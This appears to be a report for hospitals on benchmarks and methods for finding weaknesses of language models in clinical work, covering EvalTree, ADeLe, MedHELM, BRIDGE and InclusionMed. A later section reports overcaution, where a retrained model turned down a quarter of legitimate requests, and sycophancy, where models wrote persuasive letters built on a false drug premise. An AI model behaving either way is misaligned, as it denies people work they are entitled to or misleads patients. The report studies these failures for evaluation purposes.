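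Tests that use invented items may still overstate how readily a model declines to answer. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models decline more readily when a thing is made up than when it is real but obscure, as a rare disease would be. The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models tended to do the opposite. A hospital should therefore run the test with the same reasoning setting that its staff use. Failure to decline matters most when clinicians ask the model factual questions, for example about drug interactions.

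### Languages other than English

*M-GATE* (2026) has a grammar task and a translation task scored from 0 to 1. Over successive model releases, the average translation score for low-resource languages, which have little training text, rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. It is therefore unreliable to judge a current model by results from two years ago or an average model by the best model's score.

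A more direct approach is to compare a model's answers to prompts in English and in another language. *Left Behind* (2026) did this for Kazakh and Mongolian with 2,000 responses, and models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. The only model designed for many languages did worst, because it answered in a related but wrong language. If a hospital used such a model to write discharge instructions, a patient could receive fluent instructions they cannot read, and English-speaking staff might not notice.

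Some gaps in scores between languages come from flaws in the test. In the first results of *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), models scored much worse in French than in English, with losses of 17.6% for GPT-5 and 15.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models even did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu. This is implausible, given how much French text is online, and the paper shows how translation errors and scoring details distort such comparisons. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, notes that developers often use machine translation or a language model to produce test items in languages they do not speak. A clinician who speaks Somali should therefore read some of the items before a hospital trusts a poor score in that language.

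### EvalTree: grouping items to find weak branches

Each of these benchmarks tests an ability that somebody chose in advance. A model's results on individual items can also reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to name. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, the example is GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on a set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry. EvalTree finds such contrasts automatically. It builds a tree in four steps:

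1. A language model reads each item and describes the capability that the item requires.
2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into groups with similar descriptions, then splits each group again until only single items remain.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

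The user then sets an accuracy threshold *τ*. For a branch with *n* items and *k* right answers, EvalTree calculates how likely the model would be to get *k* or fewer right if its true accuracy were *τ*:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *τ*^*i* (1 − *τ*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. If *P* is small, the branch counts as weak. EvalTree reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it looks further down for the source of the problem.

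In a made-up example, the threshold is 70% and a model gets 22 of 40 drug questions right. *P* is about 3%, so the branch is weak at the usual 5% level. The branch divides into 20 questions about interactions, of which the model gets 16 right, and 20 about doses by body weight, of which it gets 6 right. EvalTree would report only the dosing questions, for which *P* is below 0.1%. The size of a branch also matters. If a branch had only 20 questions and the model got 11 right, the score would still be 55%, but *P* would be 11% and EvalTree would report nothing.

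Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches they test and instead leave users to choose a stricter *τ*. A large tree will therefore produce some false alarms, as explained earlier for subscores.

EvalTree reports several tests of its method, all with models from 2023 and 2024. When trees were built from one part of a benchmark, models also did badly on new items that belonged to the weak branches. On invented results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses, EvalTree recovered the weaknesses better than two earlier methods did. Training data generated to target the weaknesses of a small Llama model raised its mathematics accuracy 2.5 times as much as general mathematics data did, which suggests that the weak branches were real enough to act on.

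One apparent weakness turned out to be a fault in the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, which GPT-4 refused, and voters preferred models that complied. A hospital should read the items in a weak branch before concluding that the model lacks the capability.

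### How stable the weak branches are

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested EvalTree on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks, built trees from half of them and compared how the weak branches ranked on the two halves. Of the 19 rank correlations they could calculate for EvalTree, 12 were below 0.5. The weak branches still scored below the model's average in most cases, so EvalTree was better at finding weak areas than at ranking them.

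This comparison is somewhat unfair to EvalTree. Chen, Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they treated the order of EvalTree's listed branches as a ranking by severity, which it is not meant to be.

TIDE groups items by both their meaning and how models perform on them. A language model proposes ways to divide the items without seeing any results. TIDE then picks the division with the most consistent results for each model within groups and the largest differences between models. Its rank correlations were between 0.70 and 1.00.

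TIDE reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, accuracy on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, changed by only 0.7 points overall but fell by 41.2 points on questions that required calculation with large numbers. If that group of questions were representative, a hospital that looked only at the overall score would miss a serious decline.

But the groups may be very small. Seven more errors in 17 questions would produce a fall of 41.2 points. Likewise, the contract law scores of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.9% for GPT-5.4 match seven and eight right answers out of nine. The fall on DROP was also the largest difference among that test's groups, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Results like these justify writing 100 more questions of the same type, but not rejecting a model.

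A hospital that runs an open-weight model can also examine its internal activity. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into thousands of recognisable concepts. They calculated each model's average score for each concept, giving more weight to benchmark items that activated it strongly. In five small models, the method recovered known weaknesses such as sycophancy. It also showed that, for one Llama model, ten common benchmarks together missed 314 of the concepts, including some legal ones.

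### ADeLe: rating what each item demands

EvalTree and TIDE depend on the difficulty of their items, so a branch may look weak because its questions are hard for all models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rating the questions. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention to detail, and knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand).

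The levels are defined relative to people, not other models. In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in April, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer an item at level *l*, so about one in 100 could answer an item at level 3 and one in 10,000 an item at level 5. They have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on real populations.

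To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate at each level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve, which in its basic form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the demand, *s* is how steeply success falls and *a* is the ability. When the demand equals the ability, the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If *s* were 1, it would have a 79% chance on a question at level 3 and a 33% chance at level 5.

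An ability score is less sensitive than accuracy to a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions. Llama's accuracy on the natural science items was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower accuracy to below 40%, but the success rate at each difficulty level, and therefore the ability score, would stay the same.

The method relies on GPT-4o's ratings. Five of the researchers rated samples of items and discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, reached 0.83, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.74. A hospital that cannot send patients' data to an outside company could therefore rate its own questions locally, with some loss of quality.

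### Predicting success on new items

A more demanding check tested whether the ratings predict which items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to estimate the chance of success from an item's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They judged each program by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

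| What was new to the program | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained to predict success directly from the questions' text did as well on familiar tasks as the program that used the ratings, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop processor for the ratings program.

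This could help a hospital that lacks labelled errors, because rating a question does not require knowing whether the model answered it correctly. The hospital could rate a sample of its staff's questions and estimate where the model is likely to fail. With an AUROC of 0.75, the estimates would be good enough to decide which answers clinicians should review first, but not which answers are safe to leave unchecked.

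Zhou and colleagues also excluded tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically. The results therefore cover short factual and reasoning questions, and are weak evidence about tasks such as writing discharge summaries. The newest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old. Predictions for reasoning models also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. The collection has very few items above level 5, so it would need harder ones to find the limits of the best current models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe in work on propensities (what a model tends to do, not just what it can do), which include failings such as sycophancy.

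### Whether a general weakness carries over to clinical text

EvalTree, TIDE and ADeLe all checked whether their findings carried over to other benchmarks, but none reports testing whether a weakness found on general text also appears in clinical records. The other benchmarks were mostly similar to the originals. Zeng and colleagues moved from competition mathematics to college mathematics, and from one collection of chatbot conversations to others. Chen, Li and colleagues tested in both directions between MMLU, a broad exam, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it. Their results show that weaknesses can carry over between similar tests, though sometimes only slightly. All five models did worse on the groups identified as weak on the other exam, by between 1.6 and 11.7 points.

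ADeLe comes closest to being checked on medical tasks, because its 20 benchmarks include MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations with the faulty answer key. MedCalc-Bench's developers meant it to test medical knowledge, the extraction of facts from notes, and arithmetic. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, its items varied enough to measure only one of the 18 demands, attention and scanning, or finding the relevant details in a text. This suggests a model with a general weakness in finding details would also do badly on this clinical test. But the average demand was 2.0, the minimum the criteria require, and the published AUROC for new benchmarks is an average, so it does not show how well the predictions worked for MedCalc-Bench.

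General benchmarks may overstate or understate a model's clinical ability. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations, copied paragraphs and contradictory entries, so a model that handles long essays well may still struggle with a long record. A model that does badly on obscure philosophy questions may still know common drugs well and be right to answer questions about them. General results probably carry over best for mechanical limits, such as the number of tokens a model can read, and worst for knowledge.

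A hospital can test this inference by planting the same facts in general documents and in synthetic or anonymised clinical notes, at two lengths, and checking how many the model reports. Suppose that, as in the hypothetical hospital's test, the model reports 97% of the facts in short general documents and 80% in long ones. The table gives three possible results for clinical text, with invented numbers.

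| Short clinical notes | Long clinical records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 79% | The weakness with long inputs carries over |
| 96% | 95% | The weakness does not carry over to these records |
| 78% | 76% | Clinical text is difficult for the model at any length |

Shortening the input would help in the first case but do little in the other two. In the third, a hospital relying on the general benchmark would have noticed a problem with its summaries of long records but fixed the wrong thing.

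## Clinical benchmark suites and the gaps they report

A hospital can look for clinical weaknesses with tests built from clinical material instead of inferring them from general benchmarks. Researchers have combined many of these tests into suites that score a model on several kinds of clinical work. DR.BENCH, an early suite from 2023, has six tasks ranging from understanding notes to generating diagnoses, and predates almost every model now in use. Newer suites also cover work such as billing, messaging patients and placing orders.

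### A map of clinical work

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) first listed 121 tasks that people in a health system do, grouped into 22 subcategories and five broad categories: clinical decision support, note generation, patient communication, research assistance and administration. When 29 clinicians sorted the subcategories into the five categories, they matched the intended placement 96.7% of the time. The team then collected or built 37 benchmarks, so that every subcategory had at least one.

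Some items have a single right answer. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, the model reads a note about a patient who once needed a transfusion after a serious bleed and must give his HAS-BLED score, a measure of bleeding risk. The correct score is 4.

MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to rate free-text answers on 13 benchmarks, each scoring accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same criteria. Agreement between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.43. The jury therefore did about as well as another clinician would have, but the clinicians often disagreed. BERTScore, a much cheaper program that compares an answer with a reference text, reached 0.44, so the check is too small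 to show that the jury is better. The 56 answers came from only two of the 13 benchmarks, neither of which involves discharge summaries.

The published results are history, because the nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. All nine scored lowest on administration.

| MedHELM category | Benchmarks | Range of the nine models' scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
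| Note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Some of the difference between the note and administration scores must come from the grading, so the scores alone do not show that models write notes well and handle administration badly. The jury grades all six note benchmarks, while all five administration benchmarks compare the output with a fixed answer. The jury's ratings were generous, with clarity averaging between 4.7 and 5.0 out of five.

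The administration average also combines very different scores. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.90 on a test of clinic referrals and 0.30 on assigning billing codes. A hospital that wanted help only with referrals would be wrong to reject the model because of its category score of 0.61. Subcategory scores are no safer to rely on, since 15 of the 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark.

Bedi and colleagues also compared their ranking with general leaderboards. DeepSeek R1 was near the top of both, but Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on the general leaderboards to the 44th in the clinical ranking, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. Bedi and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks. With nine models, these falls are only a few places, but they are still a good reason not to choose a model for clinical use by its rank on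 a general leaderboard.

A health system can run MedHELM with the published code. Of the 37 benchmarks, 16 are public, seven require approval, and 14 are private, mostly because they contain patient data. Anyone can submit a model through the project's GitHub page, and the Stanford team will run it on the private benchmarks in a secure environment and publish the scores. A model that does much better on the public benchmarks than on comparable private ones may have seen the public items in training. The full suite cost between $805 and $1,850 per model at May 2025 prices. Every model receives the same standard prompt for a benchmark, but a hospital can add its own prompts and cases.

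### Why the best BRIDGE score is 44.8

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assembles 87 tasks in nine languages from existing datasets of text that clinicians and patients wrote in the course of care. Of these tasks, 68 come from health records or case reports and 19 from online consultations. They include spotting a drug's side effects in a note, assigning diagnostic codes and summarising a hospital stay. The version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026 covers 95 models.

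Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind BRIDGE, contrasts the best model's score of 44.8% with a score of 92 on medical exams in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*. The two figures seem to belong to different models. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues give 92 as the exam score of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 44.2 on BRIDGE. The public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2025), lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44.84. The mix-up matters little because the two models' BRIDGE scores are almost the same. A more important question is whether the drop from 92 to 45 means that models understand only half of what they read in a clinical record.

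The overall BRIDGE score averages three different measures. Tasks that ask for a label, such as a diagnosis, use accuracy. Extraction tasks use F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted. An item counts as correct only if all its attributes are correct. Free-text tasks use ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. The leaderboard lists scores for each task, so readers can calculate Gemini 2.5 Flash's average for each task type.

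| Type of task | Tasks | Main measure | Average for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing labels | 35 | Accuracy | 58 |
| Extracting or coding items in a text | 42 | F1 | 38 |
| Writing free text | 10 | ROUGE | 25 |

The free-text score of 25 is nearly meaningless in absolute terms. Two doctors could write good summaries of the same hospital stay and share few phrases, so neither summary would score close to 100 when graded against the other. But there are only ten free-text tasks, and leaving them out would raise the overall score only from about 45 to 47.

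The output format matters more. If a model does not follow the required format in an extraction task, BRIDGE treats its answer as empty. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, 51 of 52 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples show a model which items to list and how to write them down, but five are too few to teach it much medicine. On one extraction task, Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model from 2024, scored 53 with examples, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35 without them.

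Even on tasks with labels, 58 is far below 92. Some of these tasks require information that nobody could reliably read from a note, such as how long the patient will stay in hospital. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31 on that task. Others require very fine distinctions. The model got the body area right in 94% of Spanish radiology reports but got the most detailed diagnostic codes right in only 2%. Wu and colleagues had no human baseline, so it is unclear what a good doctor or a professional coder would score.

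The contrast with exams is therefore real but exaggerated. Exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model does extraction or coding, so a hospital that wants a model for either task should test it on that task. When it reads the BRIDGE results, it should look at the few-shot scores on the tasks closest to its own, and it can ignore the overall average.

### Rubrics for clinicians' questions

HealthBench avoids the problem with ROUGE by scoring answers against rubrics. Bedi and colleagues object that its rubrics reward exhaustive and cautious replies. Such replies suit a chatbot that advises the public without supervision, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may want three sentences.

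HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, partly addresses this objection. It has 525 cases in which a clinician asks the model for help, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. Long replies tend to satisfy more criteria because they cover more points, so the benchmark adjusts scores for length.

OpenAI favoured cases that were hard for its own models. This keeps scores well below the maximum but makes the cases unrepresentative of clinicians' questions, so a score of 55 does not mean that a model would do badly on nearly half of the questions clinicians ask. The selection also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage, because the benchmark includes cases they happened to fail but leaves out cases that only a competitor's model would have failed. This disadvantage is probably smaller for later OpenAI models.

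The length adjustment can make a model appear to lack medical ability. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ran 22 current models on five benchmarks, reports length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores by type of question and unadjusted scores by type of criterion. Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 passed similar shares of the criteria for medical accuracy (65.1% and 66.2%) and complete information (74.7% and 74.6%). Yet Qwen's adjusted scores were 4 to 19 points lower than Kimi's for every type of medical expertise. The most likely reason is that Qwen wrote longer replies. A hospital could check this by telling the model to be brief and running the benchmark again, which would be much cheaper than changing models.

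### From 388 benchmarks to four

The InclusionMed team screened 388 medical benchmarks for relevance, soundness, access, coverage, timeliness and ability to separate models. Of these, 370 had appeared in 2025 or 2026. Access was a serious obstacle, because only 104 benchmarks came with everything needed to reproduce their results. Eight benchmarks reached the last stage, in which the team ran the same eight models on each.

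The team called a benchmark saturated if its three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100. Three tests of medical knowledge met this criterion: XLingHealth, NEJMQA-Exams and PubHealthBench. The team also dropped any benchmark on which the standard deviation of the eight models' scores was 4 points or less. This excluded HealthBench, even though the models ranged from leading systems to much weaker ones.

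Both rules make sense for ranking models but are less suitable for finding gaps. If eight models all score around 50 on a benchmark, the benchmark cannot help a hospital choose between them, but it may show that none is good enough. A saturated exam such as MedQA can still expose a weak small model. Because InclusionMed dropped the saturated tests, it has no score for medical knowledge.

Four public benchmarks remained, and the team added a private one of its own:

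- HealthBench Professional
- PhysicianBench, in which an agent works in a simulated record system
- CHI-Bench, which covers administration in the American health system
- the health part of ALE-CLI, with 22 computing tasks from medical research
- InclusionMed-DxFiles, with 312 diagnostic puzzles adapted from the case records of Massachusetts General Hospital

The overall score is the average of the five. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48.9 each. These differences are too small to justify choosing one model over another, so the scores for particular kinds of work are more useful.

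### A profile by type of expertise

The team used tags to sort the tasks by the type of medical expertise they mainly require. The table shows the HealthBench Professional scores of the ten models that ranked highest overall. The task counts cover all five benchmarks, so HealthBench Professional may have fewer tasks in each category.

| Type of expertise | Tasks in all five benchmarks | Median score | Lowest | Highest |
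|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 32 | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 145 | 60.5 | 47.6 | 64.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 84 | 58.7 | 38.5 | 63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 632 | 55.5 | 41.9 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 107 | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 34 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 56.3 |

Medical calculation has the lowest median, and no model did well on it. The models may all share a weakness here, or the questions or rubrics may be unusually strict. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without clinicians' scores on the same questions.

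The models' scores are much further apart in safety and ethics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest score, 21.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. DeepSeek's score was almost 28 points below the median, although it was within a point of the median in medical understanding and equal to it in evidence-based medicine. A hospital that used the DeepSeek model would have good reason to investigate this gap, because neither a general lack of ability nor a hard set of questions can explain it.

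The first thing to check is whether the model answered, because some providers' filters block sensitive requests before the user sees a reply. InclusionMed retried blocked cases up to ten times and scored those still blocked as failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 had the three lowest scores in safety and ethics, and also in psychiatry, where questions about suicide or drugs might trigger a filter. If blocking caused the low scores, a hospital that ran the same open-weight model on its own computers might not have the problem.

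The second thing to check is what "safety" means, because the team tagged both tasks and individual rubric criteria. A task's tag describes the subject of the question, while a criterion's tag describes what the answer must do. A model can therefore handle a question about drug doses safely and still struggle with a question about a patient's capacity to consent. The ten models passed a median of 72.6% of the criteria about medical safety, almost the same as for medical accuracy (72.4%). The weakest area was gathering information and asking for clarification, at 66.1%, and seven of the ten models did worst on these criteria.

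Grading may also have influenced the ranking in reasoning, which combines HealthBench Professional and the diagnostic puzzles. GPT-6 Astra (58.7) and GPT-6.1 Sol (58.3) came first and second. But GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional and GPT-6.1 Sol itself graded the puzzles, so the judges' bias towards similar models may have raised their scores. The two models may well be the best at reasoning, but a hospital choosing between one of them and Claude Opus 5.5 (55.4) should repeat a sample of the tests with a judge from another company.

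### Where agents fail

GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, ranked eighth in reasoning but 20th of 22 in agency, the ability to carry out actions or produce finished work. The agency score is the average of PhysicianBench, CHI-Bench and the ALE-CLI tasks. A hospital that chose Luna because it answered doctors' questions well could be badly disappointed when using it to prepare orders.

CHI-Bench has 75 cases, 25 each on requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and coordinating care. The agent follows a handbook through many steps, and a run succeeds only if both the workflow and the written output pass. Luna succeeded in ten of 225 runs (4.4%), and the best models reached only 25.3%. Luna would still have ranked about 18th in agency without CHI-Bench, so its weakness in agency does not depend on that benchmark alone.

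Some of the gap may come from the software the model runs in. On CHI-Bench and ALE-CLI, the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex, the Gemini models in Google's Gemini CLI and the other 16 models in Claude Code. All four GPT models did worse on CHI-Bench than the leading Claude and Gemini models. A hospital that plans to run Luna in different software should therefore retest it there.

PhysicianBench shows which step an agent fails at. Each of its 100 cases contains an instruction from a clinician and a patient's record, which the agent must search before it places orders or writes notes. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The ten leading models passed about 86% of checkpoints but only 50% of cases. A case has 6.7 checkpoints on average, so if failures were independent, the pass rate for cases would be about 0.86^6.7, or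 36%. The actual rate is higher because failures tend to cluster in the same cases.

The ten models failed 912 checkpoints in all, and 469 of these (51%) tested clinical reasoning. But 53% of all checkpoints test reasoning, so this count doesn't show that it is the main weakness. The failure rate for each checkpoint type is a better measure.

| Type of checkpoint | Number | Median failure rate |
|---|---|---|
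| Finding data | 103 | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | 12.8% |
| Documentation | 99 | 14.6% |
| Carrying out actions | 112 | 17.4% |

Individual models depart from this pattern. Kimi K3 failed 34.3% of documentation checkpoints, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. A hospital using Kimi K3 would know to start by checking the notes the model writes. Since the category has 99 checkpoints, the 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for some clustering.

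### How many cases are behind a subscore

Other categories have far too few tasks to compare models reliably. InclusionMed reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 85.2 and Kimi K3 scores 29.0 on the "follow-up and monitoring" tasks in HealthBench Professional. Only seven tasks across all five benchmarks have this tag, and one of them is in PhysicianBench, so the comparison is based on at most six cases.

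The team also reports that eight of the ten models did worse on treatment than on assessment and diagnosis in PhysicianBench, which seems to confirm the pattern in HealthBench Professional. But the PhysicianBench assessment category has only seven cases, so one more success or failure changes a model's score by about 14 points. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mostly from HealthBench Professional, where the medians were 53.0 for treatment and 59.1 for assessment.

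For the types of expertise, one can make a rough calculation. Suppose that a model's scores on individual cases have a standard deviation of 35 points, an invented but plausible figure. The 95% margin of error for the average of *n* cases is then

1.96 × 35/√*n*

The margin is about 12 points for the 32 cases in patient communication and about 7 points for the 107 in safety and ethics. It would be 28 points for six cases. The margins are larger if some of the cases belong to other benchmarks. Running each case eight times, as in InclusionMed, reduces the random variation in a model's answers but does not add cases.

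By this standard, DeepSeek's shortfall in safety and ethics is probably real, as is the 22-point difference between the medians for patient communication and medical calculation. Patient communication leads clinical decision-making by about 14 points, which is barely more than the margin of error for patient communication alone. All ten models show this lead, but they answered the same questions, so if the few on patient communication happened to be easy, every model's score would have risen.

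### Gaps that recur

Omissions in summaries are the best example of a gap that appears in suites with different items and grading. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical teaching material, which gave them a list of the facts behind each record. The best of ten models missed about half of the clinically relevant findings when summarising a record. A doctor might reasonably leave out some of these findings, so that figure probably overstates the problem. But the MedHELM jurors, who used a quite different method, also gave their lowest ratings for completeness, with averages between 3.4 and 3.8 out of five. The overall scores hid this weakness because they also included high marks for clarity.

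Park and colleagues also show how much a gap depends on which physicians the models are compared with. When models had to list a patient's diagnoses, the best model had an F1 score of 0.73, weighted toward severe conditions. Seven physicians averaged the same score on a matched set of records, but the best of them scored 0.89.

Models assign medical codes poorly in both MedHELM and BRIDGE. The nine models in MedHELM scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on billing codes, and the leading models on BRIDGE were almost always wrong about the most detailed diagnostic codes. The suites use different records, and BRIDGE adds other languages. Both suites require exact codes, which is appropriate here because insurers do too.

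The evidence on administration in general is weaker. Administration is the lowest-scoring category in MedHELM, and the best CHI-Bench score is 25.3%. But the MedHELM figure depends partly on billing codes and on stricter grading, while CHI-Bench gives no credit for nearly correct cases. These scores therefore cannot show whether models are worse at administration than at clinical work of equal difficulty.

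MedHELM and InclusionMed also both report a gap in medical calculation, but neither shows how large it is. In MedHELM, models did poorly on MedCalc-Bench, whose original answer key was often wrong. InclusionMed's evidence comes from at most 34 tasks. It would still be sensible to check a model's calculations before relying on them.

Other findings each come from only one suite. They include the low scores for safety and ethics, the failure to ask for missing information, and a median of 42.2 on HealthBench Professional questions about diseases that affect several organ systems. A hospital can use these findings to decide what to test next. Models score well on patient communication in both MedHELM and InclusionMed, but both suites depend heavily on LLM judges, so the scores may partly reflect a fluent style.

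### What the suites leave out

InclusionMed has no benchmark meant mainly for patients' own use of AI. HealthBench includes messages from patients but grades only the model's next reply. MedHELM's tests of patient communication grade the model's written answers and instructions, or how it classifies messages. None of these suites tests whether a worried parent understands the reply and goes to hospital.

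Settings outside the United States are also rare. InclusionMed could identify a country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. CHI-Bench is about American insurance, so it is of little use to a hospital in a country where operations do not need an insurer's approval. The multilingual XLingHealth might have broadened the selection, but it was one of the three saturated tests.

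The other suites fill part of this gap. More than half of the BRIDGE tasks are in languages other than English, and MedHELM has private data on counselling in India and care plans in Nigeria. But these suites test reading and writing, and BRIDGE has no tasks in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. A Kenyan hospital that wanted to test whether an agent could place orders from Swahili notes would have to write its own cases.

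## Experiments that alter the questions or repeat the test over time

A benchmark suite can show that a model scores badly on one kind of work without showing why. Tasks on billing codes and clinical notes, for example, differ in subject, answer format and grader. An experiment can separate these possible causes by changing only one feature of an item and comparing the model's answers to the two versions. Researchers also rerun the same items later to find out whether the model has changed.

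### Requests based on a false premise

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use their knowledge when responding to requests. This is the sycophancy experiment that Kellogg and colleagues cite in support of using benchmarks. The team chose 50 drugs with one brand name and one generic name each, and asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug has new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. Both names refer to the same drug, and the models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so a model that used this knowledge would object to the request.

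GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B in 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 cases.

The team then added a line to the prompt telling the models they could refuse, and GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When the team also told the models to recall how the two names relate, both refused 47 requests and explained why. With the same hints, Llama 3 8B refused far more often, but in 33 cases it didn't give the right reason. The larger models' failure therefore depended on the prompt as well as the model. If a hospital runs a sycophancy benchmark with the tester's prompt, it could find a gap that its own prompt already fixes.

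Further training also worked. The team trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of illogical requests with good refusals, then tested it on cancer drugs not in the examples. It refused 12 of 100 such requests before training and all 100 afterwards, giving the right reason in 79. Its scores on ten other benchmarks, including US medical licensing exams, barely changed. A hospital that tracked only those scores would not have noticed this improvement, or noticed if a later update undid it.

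A drawback of the training was that GPT-4o mini fulfilled only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama 3 8B, which had the same training, fulfilled only 12. Chen, Gao and colleagues call this a successful balance, but a tool that turns down a quarter of reasonable requests would annoy its users. Ten of the 20 requests concerned real drug recalls. The original request is therefore less absurd than it looks, since a fault in one manufacturer's tablets can be a good reason to switch to another version of the same drug.

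### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, this option replaced "Reassurance", and the model had to reject every other option to answer correctly. A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

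| Model | Right answers out of 68, original | Right answers out of 68, altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, and that the drops in score suggest pattern matching. This is plausible, but exam questions usually ask for the best of the available answers, so a model may instead have learned to pick the least bad option rather than reject them all. Asking the same 68 questions without any options could test this. If a model answers "reassurance" without options but doesn't choose "None of the other answers" when given them, its error comes from the format rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

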